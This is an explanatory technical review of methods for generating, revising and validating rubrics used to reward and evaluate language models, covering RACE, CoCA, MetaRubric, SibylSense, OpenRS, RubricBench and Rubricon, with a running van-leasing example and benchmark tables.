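RACE, the method in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, also uses one Qwen3-8B for both roles, but trains them in alternating phases. EvoLM, an earlier method, switched roles every 50 steps. When the RACE experiments used that schedule, 32% of response groups had identical scores at step 200 and 44% at step 1,000, and the policy learns nothing from such groups.

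Identical scores can mean that the rubric overlooks real differences or that there are hardly any differences to find. RACE therefore sorts each group of eight responses by both its scores and its text:

| Scores | Responses | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | Any | Train the policy |
| Nearly identical | Varied | Save for training the generator |
| Nearly identical | Nearly identical | Neither |

RACE ignores a group of eight answers about the van if they all recommend leasing in almost the same words, because no rubric could usefully separate them. But if four answers work out the resale value and four don't, and all eight score 0.9, the rubric is failing to capture that difference.

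RACE initially treats a group's scores as nearly identical if their standard deviation is at most 0.03 or at least 70% of the pairs tie. It compares the responses' texts by measuring how many three-word sequences they repeat and how similar their embeddings are. During training, it adjusts the score thresholds so that about 20% of groups are excluded from policy training.

Policy training continues until too many groups have scores that are both high and nearly identical. The generator then trains until its average reward stops rising. RACE also adjusts these switching points, aiming for about 25 steps of policy training and 12 of generator training.

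For generator training, RACE takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from each saved group. The generator sees only the prompt and writes eight rubrics. A frozen judge, Qwen3-1.7B, scores both responses with each one, and the rubric earns

reward = new gap ÷ (old gap or 0.05, whichever is larger), limited to the range from −1 to 1

The old and new gaps are the differences between the two responses' scores under the old and new rubrics. The new gap is negative if the new rubric reverses their order. Suppose two van answers scored 0.90 and 0.87 under the old rubric. A new rubric that gives them 0.80 and 0.76 earns 0.04/0.05, or 0.8, while one that gives them 0.6 and 0.8 earns −1.

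This reward depends on the rubric that has just failed. If the answer that scored 0.87 was actually better, a rubric that corrects the order gets the lowest possible reward. Only about 5% of the saved pairs had an old gap below 0.025, so the scores were rarely a near tie, but the method has no independent evidence that the order was right. The frozen judge keeps the grading standard from changing along with the policy, but it can't establish which response people would prefer.

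RACE averaged 73.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM and 71.0% and 70.1% for static rubrics written by GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B, respectively. The benchmarks cover mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, mostly with definite answers, so they are weak evidence of performance on open-ended advice. RACE's results come from three new runs, while the baseline figures come from earlier reports.

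Every method had 500 policy updates. RACE also had about 200 generator updates to the same model, so the static controls did not have equal compute. EvoLM had 500 generator updates, so extra training doesn't explain RACE's lead over it. But the lead depended on the settings. With either shorter phases or a target of 10% of groups missing policy training instead of 20%, RACE averaged 71.4%, almost the same as EvoLM.

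RACE's criteria became more specific. The share that stated a concrete expected value rose from 10% to 18%. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, RACE's final rubric requires an area of 144, while EvoLM's requires only the correct maximum.

However, the criteria remained easy for the policy. Throughout training, every response scored at least 0.8 in about three quarters of the groups, and the average spread of scores within groups shrank from 0.073 to 0.064. RACE kept the share of groups whose responses all got the same score near 24%, which is better than letting it rise but doesn't show that the rubrics became more demanding.

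### CoCA: responses with and without the rubric

A policy may fail a criterion because it lacks the ability or because it didn't think of the point. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, distinguish the two by having the policy write four responses from the prompt alone and four with the rubric in view. Their method, CoCA, then treats each criterion according to the results:

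| Without the rubric | With the rubric | Treatment of the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed | All succeed | Make it stricter |
| All fail | All fail | Make it easier |
| All fail | Some succeed | Keep it and teach the behaviour |
| Some succeed | Any result | Keep it |
| All succeed | Some fail | Keep it |

If answers about the van mention resale value only when the policy is given the rubric, the policy can evidently do the calculation but needs to learn to do it unprompted. CoCA searches the responses written with the rubric for one that meets every criterion met only with the rubric's help and that beats the best response written without it. The model then predicts each next word of the best unaided response twice, once given those criteria and the better response, and once without them. Training moves the unaided predictions toward the aided ones. If no response qualifies, CoCA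 uses ordinary reinforcement learning to improve the responses written with the rubric.

In CoCA, DeepSeek-V3.2 both rewrites the criteria and serves as the judge, but it is not trained. It is instructed to preserve the criteria's intent and weight. The rewritten criteria apply to one update, and the next time the prompt is used, rewriting starts from the original rubric. This limits drift, since a bad revision can't become the basis for the next one.

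A model that audited samples of CoCA's revisions found that 94% to 98% preserved the original intent, but a single revision can still lose something important. In one published example, the criterion required asking where the user, a clinician, was located. No response did, so CoCA relaxed the criterion to accept an acknowledgement that practice differs by region. Fan and Yoon treat credit for such a remark as a judging error, but the revised criterion awards it. The change rewards a remark that doesn't bring the policy any closer to asking the question, though partial credit may be a sensible intermediate step in other cases.

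CoCA has a static control with equal numbers of responses. These are Qwen3-8B's averages on three medical benchmarks:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Static rubric | 4 | 52.0 |
| Static rubric | 8 | 53.6 |
| Static rubric | 12 | 54.5 |
| CoCA | 8 | 55.0 |
| CoCA | 12 | 56.7 |

Doubling the number of responses cuts CoCA's initial 3-point lead over the static rubric roughly in half. CoCA still leads by 1.4 points with eight responses and by 2.2 with twelve (eight written without the rubric and four with it).

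CoCA takes longer to train than a static rubric with the same number of responses, because it also has to rewrite criteria and judge responses again. Training for 500 steps took an estimated 51 hours, compared with 25 for the static rubric with four responses. Given similar training time, the two scored almost the same on HealthBench's hardest cases. CoCA scored 42.2 after 22.5 hours, and the static rubric scored 41.9 after its full 25 hours.

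Rewriting the criteria accounts for most of CoCA's benefit on HealthBench. Rewriting alone raised the score from 41.9 to 46.3, and the full method raised it to 46.9. On LLMEval-Med, however, rewriting alone lowered the score from 49.9 to 48.7, while the full method raised it to 52.8.

### MetaRubric: revisions that must keep the original meaning

MetaRubric, the method by Fan and Yoon, lets revisions accumulate but checks them more strictly. After each stage of training, a model reads one of the policy's responses and proposes a clearer wording for a criterion. The revision takes effect only if it passes two tests:

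- On 20 held-out cases, it must bring the judge's verdicts closer to a set of reference verdicts, by more than 0.02.
- A separate review must find that it still expresses the original requirement.

The review compares each revision with the original rubric, not the latest version, so small changes in meaning shouldn't add up unnoticed. Suppose the van rubric says "considers the resale value", and the policy earns credit by remarking that vans lose value. MetaRubric could change the wording to "subtracts the expected resale value from the cost of buying". It should reject "mentions that vans lose value", even if the policy usually does that.

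MetaRubric also shifts weight toward groups of criteria that the policy often fails:

new adjustment = old adjustment + 0.1 × (the group's failure rate − the average failure rate)

The group's original weight is multiplied by *e* raised to this adjustment. If the policy fails one group 60% of the time and the average failure rate is 40%, the group's weight rises by about 2%. No weight can rise more than 20% above its original value, and an optional criterion can't outweigh an essential one.

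The weak point is the model that enforces these rules. In the HealthBench experiments, GPT-5.4-mini judges the responses, proposes the revisions, supplies the reference verdicts and reviews the meaning, though in separate calls. It is prone to giving false credit, and if it misreads a requirement the same way each time, all the checks may pass. The published settings also allow at most one proposal between stages, which is hard to reconcile with the 4,727 HealthBench criteria the paper counts as revised.

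With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric scored 13.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.6 for GRPO with a static judge. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 13.3 without adapting the rubric. With the larger Qwen3-8B, MetaRubric scored 10.3 and Dr. GRPO scored 9.7. Each result comes from one run, and Fan and Yoon report no static control with equal compute.

### RLAC and SibylSense: learning from attacks

RLAC (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), a 2025 method by Wu and colleagues, uses a critic that looks for the most important fault in a response instead of writing a full rubric. According to *SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026), the critic proposes likely failures, an outside validator checks them, and both the critic and the policy learn from the results. For the van question, the critic might point to the stated mileage charge, and the validator would check it against the lease.

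RLAC relies on an outside validator, so the critic isn't rewarded for inventing faults that the validator rejects. Checking a few likely failures also takes less work than checking every criterion. But the approach needs faults that a validator can confirm, such as a wrong charge, which is easy to look up. Checking a complaint like "the advice doesn't suit this owner" may depend on another model's opinion.

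SibylSense uses expert answers as its anchor and leaves the generator, Qwen3-32B, untrained. What changes is a memory of criteria that have worked before. The method starts with eight questions that have expert answers and has Qwen3-8B write four other answers to each. It then repeats these steps:

1. The generator proposes criteria. It sees the expert answers only on the first pass, and later relies on the memory.
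2. GPT-4o scores the expert answer and the four others on each criterion.
3. The criterion's value is the expert answer's score minus the average score of the others, with a deduction if repeated scores vary.
4. The criterion enters the memory under a heading such as "direct answer". The most valuable criteria under each heading guide the next proposals.

After the memory stabilizes, an outer loop trains a policy to satisfy the current rubrics, and the expert answers are then compared with the policy's answers instead of the earlier ones. Criteria that the policy has learned to meet no longer distinguish its answers from the expert answers, so the generator has to find something else that the expert answers do better. RubricArmor also attacks its rubrics, but it uses prompted responses and does so before training begins.

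One medical example shows both the benefit and a problem. A patient has had stroke symptoms for five hours, and the expert recommends removing the clot mechanically because the usual drug works best within about four and a half hours. Before the attack, some of the highest-valued criteria in memory required a single paragraph without Markdown. After the attack, the memory gained a criterion for comparing the recommended treatment with the alternatives.

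The new criterion is clearly better, but the formatting criteria had scored well because the expert answers happened to be short and plain. An expert answer is a sound anchor for the right treatment and a poor one for layout. The final test may share this bias, because its judge, o4-mini, treated the expert answer as the gold standard. These are the trained policies' win rates against the untrained model:

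| Source of the rubrics | Medical questions | Summaries of government reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rubrics supplied with the dataset | 49.6% | not available |
| Prompted with examples | 51.2% | 48.9% |
| SibylSense without attacks | 56.0% | 52.6% |
| SibylSense with attacks | 60.6% | 52.9% |

The attacks added 4.6 points on medical questions but only 0.3 on summaries. They also require training an extra policy, and Xu and colleagues don't report a static control that used the same total compute.

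### Rubric Curriculum RL: the same criteria in sequence

A reward can change during training even when the criteria are written in advance. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fixed, hand-written list and introduces one criterion at a time, every 100 steps for story writing. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones share the rest equally, so with five active criteria, each of the earlier four gets 0.125. The wording never changes, and no model learns to write criteria.

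An experiment supports moving on from a criterion during training. When researchers trained models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, performance on that criterion kept improving for 200 steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

A frozen copy of the starting model acts as the judge. It compares the policy's stories two at a time on each active criterion, and a story's reward depends on how often it wins. Since both this kind of scoring and the gradual introduction of criteria could help, Motwani and colleagues tested them separately. The win rates are for Qwen3-4B against its untrained version on FictionBench:

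| How criteria enter | How the judge scores | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | One story at a time | 57.5% |
| All at once, with some dropped at random | One story at a time | 65.7% |
| All at once | In pairs | 69.6% |
| Gradually | One story at a time | 55.7% |
| Gradually | In pairs | 73.9% |

For fiction, most of the gain comes from having the judge compare stories in pairs. Introducing the criteria gradually adds another 4.3 points, but does not help when the judge scores stories separately. Three other orders of the criteria produced win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, so the original order was not essential. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

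On HealthBench, introducing criteria gradually mattered more. When responses were scored separately, a list of 13 general criteria improved the score by 8.3% if used all at once and by 13.4% if introduced gradually. Comparing responses in pairs raised the gain to 14.6%, while instance-specific rubrics gave 13.5%. The list was derived from HealthBench's own rubrics, which gave it an advantage on this test. But the criteria were the same whether introduced all at once or gradually, so some of the benefit usually credited to new criteria may come from changing what the reward emphasises.

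## Changing rubrics during evaluation

A rubric may also need to change when no model is in training. People who read real responses often find that their criteria miss something they care about. Newer models may meet nearly every criterion, so the verdicts carry less information. Chen and colleagues observe that evaluation methods consistently lag behind the models they assess. Revising the rubric can help with both problems, but it makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

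### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named the first problem "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* People need criteria to grade responses, but they also work out their criteria by grading responses. The researchers observed this in nine people who build products with language models, including software engineers, startup executives and consultants.

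The supplied task used 100 tweets. For each one, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to list up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, without extracting hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build an automatic evaluation with a tool called EvalGen, which works as follows:

1. GPT-4 suggests yes/no criteria, and the user edits, deletes or adds to them.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either short programs or instructions for a judge model.
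3. Meanwhile, the user marks responses as good or bad.
4. EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that agrees best with the user's marks.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad response, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any response that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more responses, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One of these two also twice marked responses as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks.

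Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike in the list at all, while another wanted it there without the hashtag symbol. EvalGen gave both a program that checked for the symbol, which suited only the second.

Adding a criterion for an unforeseen fault usually improves a rubric. Relaxing a requirement from "all" to "most" is harder to assess, because it may correct a rule that was too strict or lower the standard to fit what the model does. For example, if ten answers to the van question all mention tax but none works out its effect, a reviewer might start to accept a mention as enough, and answers that never work out the effect would then meet the criterion.

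A study of nine people working for under an hour can't show how common criteria drift is, or whether people eventually stop changing their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would end the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to particular responses, and a new model or prompt produces different responses. They compare the process to teachers revising their scoring rules and regrading earlier work as they see more students' mistakes. Marking some responses before choosing criteria helped the two participants who tried it, but they still revised their criteria later.

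A separate test compared EvalGen with an automatic predecessor that doesn't let people edit the criteria. On product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad responses and the predecessor's caught 49%, while both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On medical transcripts, the two tied. The researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria and labelled the responses, so other users might gain less.

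### Experts who keep revising

RubricsTree, developed by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google Research, includes revision by experts as part of its method. The system evaluates chatbots that give health advice based on a user's medical records and data from wearable devices. It has more than 100 yes/no criteria, arranged under headings such as medical skill and memory of the user's health.

Eight health researchers and engineers and a lead physician built the tree over several rounds, reading about 4,000 real user questions. In each round, they looked for requirements that the existing criteria couldn't check. The paper expresses their goal as choosing additions that minimise

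(sum over questions of the share of requirements still unchecked) + (number of criteria added)

By this formula, a criterion that covers a tenth of what a question requires is worth adding only if it does so for more than ten questions. The formula only describes adding criteria, so it provides no rule for removing one that every chatbot now meets.

The criteria also vary by question. A model starts at the top of the tree and follows only the branches relevant to the question. Its choices matched experts' labels 80.6% of the time. When a model considered every criterion separately, the match was 76.1% and the process took over ten times as long. The researchers acknowledge that the model choosing the branches may skip a rare criterion that matters for safety. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* describes an earlier Google method that also uses a small set of yes/no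 criteria for each question, and that method increased agreement between graders.

Six experts then scored responses for comparison. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the experts' overall scores was 0.876 for RubricsTree and 0.291 for an existing Google evaluator based on general principles. Agreement on individual criteria, corrected for chance, was 0.787 for RubricsTree and 0.431 for the Google evaluator. The panels that built and tested the tree had "mostly" different members. Each included one physician, with the same description, so the same person may have served on both.

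In another test, the researchers gave the chatbot false health data, such as invented blood-pressure readings. RubricsTree lowered the score in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of question, compared with 49% to 58% for the older evaluator. RubricsTree was less reliable when important instructions were missing, lowering the score in 63% to 76% of cases.

These results support the finished tree, but they don't necessarily show that the revisions improved it, because Zhang and colleagues don't compare an early version with a later one. The older evaluator also differs from the tree in more than age, and much of the gain may come from replacing broad grades with specific yes/no questions. Zhang and colleagues also expect that other populations, languages or care settings would need further rounds of work by experts.

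### OpenRS: a new rubric for every pair

*Open Rubric System* (OpenRS; Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes its criteria much more often. A judge model writes a new rubric for each pair of responses, guided by a fixed set of principles called a meta-rubric. These principles include meeting needs the user hasn't stated, avoiding invented facts and putting the most important information first. They don't produce a score themselves.

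The researchers refine the general principles before evaluation begins. In each round, a model proposes 32 edited versions, a judge tests each one on about 2,000 response pairs labelled by people, and the best four survive. For fields with varied tastes, experts approve further edits. The judge itself needs no training, and it compares two responses as follows:

1. It analyses the question and sets "red lines" on safety, explicit instructions and key facts.
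2. It lists one to five decisive differences between the responses and labels each as a veto, core, important or a highlight.
3. It turns these differences into weighted criteria, with the principles as a guide.
4. It gives a verdict on each criterion, from −2 if the first response is much worse to 2 if it is much better. If only one response crosses a red line, the verdict is −100 or 100.
5. A program calculates the weighted average of the verdicts.
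6. The judge repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order. If the two results conflict, the pair counts as "Same".

Suppose a judge compares two answers about a van. Answer A is much better than answer B on resale value (+2, weight 3) but slightly worse on tax and on ending the lease early (−1 each, weight 1 each). Its weighted average is (3 × 2 − 1 − 1) ÷ 5, or 0.8. If A also contains an invented tax rule, and the judge adds a veto criterion with weight 3 and a score of −100, the average becomes (4 − 300) ÷ 8, or −37. The veto prevents easy points from making up for a serious fault, but a veto applied by mistake lowers the score just as much.

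With Qwen3-235B as the judge, OpenRS averaged 89.4% on four sets of response pairs, compared with 84.3% for the best open reward model. Removing or replacing parts of the system had these effects:

| Version | RewardBench 2 | Chinese user preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Full OpenRS | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| No separate listing of differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
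| Each response scored separately | 86.1% | 76.2% |
| Original principles, before refinement | 85.4% | 74.6% |

Going back to the original principles hurt performance the most, so the fixed part of OpenRS matters at least as much as the part that changes. None of these experiments removes the red lines, so how much the red lines contribute is unknown.

The best reward model is also much smaller than Qwen3-235B. When both methods used Qwen3-8B, OpenRS still averaged 82.6%, against 77.6% for the reward model. It led by 10 to 16 points on RM-Bench and JudgeBench but trailed by about 3 on each of the other two sets. The way undecided pairs were scored may have helped OpenRS, since a reward model rarely leaves a pair undecided. On RM-Bench, the Qwen3-8B judge called 15.1% of pairs "Same", yet its reported accuracy is 92.4%, so those pairs can't all have counted as errors.

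### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Writing a rubric for each pair can produce preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose three van answers cover three topics to different degrees, where 0 means not at all, 1 partly and 2 fully:

| Answer | Resale value | Tax | Ending the lease early |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For each pair, the judge gives the largest difference a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1:

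| Comparison | Resale value | Tax | Ending the lease early | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 × 2 | 1 × −1 | 1 × −1 | 0.8 |
| B against C | 1 × −1 | 3 × 2 | 1 × −1 | 0.8 |
| C against A | 1 × −1 | 1 × −1 | 3 × 2 | 0.8 |

Every answer beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin. Each rubric looks sensible on its own, but each gives the most weight to a different topic. If all three comparisons used the weights from the first, A would still beat B by 0.8, but C would beat B by 0.4 and A would beat C by 0.4, giving a clear order of A, C, B. If the weights are fixed and each verdict is the difference between two coverage levels, the three scores around the circle (A over B, B over C and C over A) add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. A judge that compares answers inconsistently could still create a circle with a fixed rubric.

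Swapping the order of the responses exposes contradictions within a pair but not circular preferences among three responses. Jia and colleagues don't report how often these circles occur. Their training method could hide them, because it compares every response with one reference chosen at random from the group. In the example, C ranks highest if A is the reference, A if B is, and B if C is, so the reward would depend on which response was chosen.

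An evaluator who wants a ranking can instead compare every system with every other and count the wins. This would produce a three-way tie in the example. But ten systems require 45 comparisons for each prompt, or 90 if each pair is judged in both orders. Comparing each system with the same reference response takes less work but doesn't fully solve the problem, since OpenRS would still write a different rubric for each comparison.

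### Comparing scores across versions

Revising a shared rubric creates a simpler problem. Suppose version 1 of the van rubric gives 5 points for the cost comparison, 3 for tax and 1 for mileage. Version 2 drops mileage, which almost every answer now mentions, and gives 5 points for the charge for ending the lease early. An older model covers cost and mileage, and a newer one covers cost, tax and mileage:

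| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Cost and tax only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 6/9 = 0.67 | 5/13 = 0.38 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Newer | 9/9 = 1.00 | 8/13 = 0.62 | 8/8 = 1.00 |

If a report compares the older model's score from version 1 with the newer model's score from version 2, the newer model seems slightly worse, even though it does better under either version. Every published score therefore needs a version number. The record for that version should include the exact criteria and weights, the judge model and its instructions, since a new judge can also change the scores.

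Permanent labels for criteria make the changes easier to trace. In *APTER* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics based on expert criteria, each source criterion keeps its label when models rewrite or merge the items derived from it. The set of source criteria stays fixed during each training run, and experts can revise it between runs. *Rubrics on Trial* keeps a history of added, removed and rejected criteria so that the model proposing the next change can account for earlier failures.

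Only some disagreements call for a new version of the rubric. The experts in *APTER* first decide whether the problem is a real failure in the response, a mistake by the judge, a faulty rubric for that question, or a faulty underlying criterion. If the judge made a mistake, the fix is to correct the judge, because rewriting a sound criterion to fit the mistake could make the rubric worse.

Rescoring old responses with the revised rubric puts all the systems back on one scale, provided the responses were saved. If the judge decides on each criterion separately and hasn't changed, it only needs to score the new and reworded criteria. FinResearchBench II, for example, has 2,600 criteria in total and ten reports per question, so one judge makes 26,000 verdicts. Replacing a fifth of the criteria would require 5,200 new verdicts. If the original judge is no longer available, another judge has to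 redo all 26,000.

A biased revision to a rubric remains unfair even if the systems are rescored with it. If reviewers read only the newer model's answers, they will mostly add criteria for that model's faults and miss the faults of other models. It is safer to read answers from every system on one set of prompts, freeze the revised rubric, and then compare the systems on different prompts. Reviewers are then also less tempted to relax a criterion because a favoured system fails it.

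A rubric can also combine a fixed core with a part that changes, as DR Tulu's does in training. If cost and tax form the core of the van rubric, the scores in the last column of the table stay comparable across versions, and the evaluator can report the changing part separately. RubricsTree similarly calculates a separate score for each main branch, so an evaluator can revise one branch without changing the scores for the others. The core eventually needs replacing too, because scores on it can't show further improvement once a model gets full marks, as the newer model in the van example already does. Before replacing the core, an evaluator can score the same responses with the old and new versions to see how much of the change in scores comes from the rubric.

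## How generated rubrics compare with human-written ones

Suppose an accountant writes one rubric for the van question and a model writes another. Researchers have four main ways to find out whether the model's rubric is good enough to use:

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the expert's text | How many of the accountant's criteria the generated rubric also contains | A good criterion that the accountant did not think of |
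| Agreement with human preferences | How often the response that people prefer gets the higher score | A bad criterion, such as one about tables, that happens to pick the right response |
| Agreement with the expert rubric's ranking | Whether both rubrics put the same set of responses in the same order | Mistakes in the accountant's rubric |
| Training | How good a policy becomes when the rubric supplies its reward | Whether the rubric, the judge or the training settings produced the result |

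The last three tests also depend on the judge that applies the rubric, so a weak judge can make a good rubric look bad. Different tests can also give different results. In Gunjal and colleagues' training experiments, generated rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics, but RubricBench, which tests against human preferences, showed a wide gap between generated and human-written rubrics.

### RubricBench: pairs that mislead a superficial judge

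Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, assembled 1,147 pairs of responses on which a superficial judge should go wrong. They started from three existing sets of pairs with preference labels and kept a pair if it met at least one of these conditions:

- The prompt makes several demands, some of them unstated. A request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents, for example, implies that the answer should avoid jargon.
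- The worse response looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.
- Judge models make at least two kinds of reasoning error when they assess the pair.

Two van answers would qualify if the accountant preferred a short one that subtracts the resale value to a long, well-formatted one that doesn't.

Two annotators then wrote separate rubrics for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged them. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria. Seven judge models chose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric they had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric:

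| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

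Without a rubric, two of the judges did worse than guessing, which is possible because the selection favours pairs in which the obvious choice is wrong. Writing a rubric first helped every judge, but only DeepSeek gained more than 6.5 points.

Sampling more rubrics did not close the gap with human-written ones. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, far higher than with a complete rubric it generated itself.

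The generated rubrics seem to be a bigger problem than the judges. On 100 of the pairs, people chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83% to 54% with the same switch.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the text of the rubrics. Under a strict rule, two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. Five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria had no human match. But similarity to the human rubrics did not reliably predict accuracy. CheckEval, which starts from headings chosen by people, recovered the most human criteria (53.8%), but with DeepSeek as the judge it was 4 points less accurate than the OpenRubrics prompt, which recovered 47.5%.

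### Why the generated rubrics failed

The paper's explanation is that models turn explicit instructions into criteria but miss the unstated rules that people consider most important, and then fill the rubric with side issues. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the model to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours a response based on a made-up rate of 3%.

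The gap between generated and human-written rubrics is widest on safety, where the better response is often a refusal. A rubric that checks whether the response did what the user asked will penalise that refusal. DeepSeek picked the better response in 31.3% of the safety pairs with its own rubrics and 95.0% with human ones, though safety makes up only 7% of the benchmark.

A gap of about 26 points probably overstates the difference on ordinary prompts. One of the filters selects pairs on which judge models reason badly, and similar models are likely to miss the same things when they write rubrics. The human rubrics had two authors, a reviewer and spot checks against real responses, while models wrote most of the generated ones in a single attempt from the prompt alone. The experiment leaves out methods such as RRD, which use sample responses and then refine the criteria.

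### Rubricon and its rivals

Tkachenko and colleagues did test such methods, although they built one of them, Rubricon, themselves. They compared it with four others: RRD, the 8-billion-parameter generator from OpenRubrics, the generator that Lv and colleagues trained on preferences between research reports, and a Codex agent that could choose how to write a rubric.

GPT-5 mini used each generated rubric to score eight responses to every prompt, then scored the same responses with the expert rubric. The first five columns of results show the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. ProfBench covers professional tasks, and ACE covers consumer ones such as shopping and cooking. The last column shows accuracy on RubricBench.

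| Generator | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench | Average | Criteria per rubric | RubricBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 0.167 | 9.6 | 57.5% |
| Lv's generator | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.172 | 0.246 | 20.5 | 52.9% |
| Lv's generator, with added context | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.279 | 0.300 | 20.6 | 52.4% |
| Codex agent | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 | 0.318 | 27.7 | 59.3% |
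| RRD | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 0.393 | 25.4 | 58.7% |
| Rubricon | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 | 0.428 | 32.3 | 59.8% |

The rubric sizes are averages over the first four benchmarks, where the expert rubrics average 17.3 criteria. Rubricon comes closest to the experts' rankings, using rubrics almost twice as long as the experts' own.

Even the best of these correlations is modest. For eight responses without ties, the rank correlation is

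correlation = 1 − (sum of *d*²) ÷ 84

where *d* is the number of places by which a response's two ranks differ. An average of 0.428 means that a response typically sits about 2.4 places from where the expert rubric puts it, using the root mean square. For RRD the figure is 2.5, and for a random order it is 3.2. Nobody measured how closely two experts' rubrics would agree, so it is unclear how much better a generator could do.

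Rubricon's lead over RRD is also uncertain on some benchmarks. ProfBench has only 28 tasks, and the standard error of each method's result there is about 0.08, more than twice the lead.

The low scores of the two trained generators are weak evidence about the value of training. These generators, OpenRubrics and the standard version of Lv's, used much smaller models than the other methods and received only the prompt. Rubricon, RRD and the agent all ran on GPT-5.1 and received sample responses, plus an expert's reasoning on PRBench and an expert's answer on HealthBench. When Lv's generator received the same material, its PRBench score rose from 0.226 to 0.353, even though it had not been trained to use such material.

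### The pairs that the accuracy figures leave out

Accuracy on RubricBench covers only pairs whose two scores differ by more than 0.10. Tkachenko and colleagues chose this margin so that noise in the judge's verdicts would not count as a preference. But each method's accuracy is then measured on a different set of pairs, which can leave out the hard cases if the method's scores rarely differ by that much. The scores differed by more than 0.10 in 51% of comparisons for Rubricon, 46% for the agent and 62% for OpenRubrics.

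If every omitted comparison earned half a point, as a guess would on average, Rubricon would score 55.0%, RRD 54.9%, OpenRubrics 54.6% and the agent 54.3%. The four are practically tied on this test, and all are far below the 82.9% that GPT-5.1 reached with human rubrics. However, GPT-5.1 compared the responses side by side instead of scoring them separately.

In the HealthBench training test described earlier, Qwen3.5-9B started at about 0.61 and reached 0.708 with RRD's rubrics and 0.739 with Rubricon's, so RRD's rubrics produced about three quarters of Rubricon's improvement. The experiment trained no policy on the physicians' rubrics, so it doesn't measure how far either method falls short of human writers.

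### Consistent scores are not always correct

A model may apply its own rubric in the same way every time and still apply it wrongly. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, studied this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote a handful of criteria for a task and then scored responses with them. To measure consistency, the researchers compared each model's scores with and without worked examples in its instructions. These are averages over the five models:

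| Responses | Consistency, own rubric | Consistency, human rubric | Correlation with people's scores, human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue | 76% | 85% | 0.79 |
| Assistants' replies | 75% | 78% | 0.48 |
| News summaries | 63% | 60% | 0.38 |
| Biomedical summaries | 64% | 60% | 0.16 |

In Siro and colleagues' study, consistency across all four tasks averages 69% with the models' own rubrics and 71% with the human ones. These averages don't support the study's conclusion that models handle their own criteria better than human ones.

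Both consistency and agreement with people are lower for summaries than for dialogue or assistants' replies. The two kinds of summary have similar consistency, but agreement with people is much lower for the biomedical ones. Agreement was measured using human-written rubrics, so the low figures reflect a weakness in judging rather than in writing criteria. The paper attributes this weakness to factual content. But the experts scored the biomedical summaries on readability, coherence, redundancy and informativeness, so the length and difficulty of the texts may matter as much as the facts.

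Different models may also interpret a rubric for specialist material differently. When several models applied the same rubric to dialogue, their agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.81 depending on the criterion, where 1 is perfect agreement. On biomedical summaries, their agreement never exceeded 0.19.

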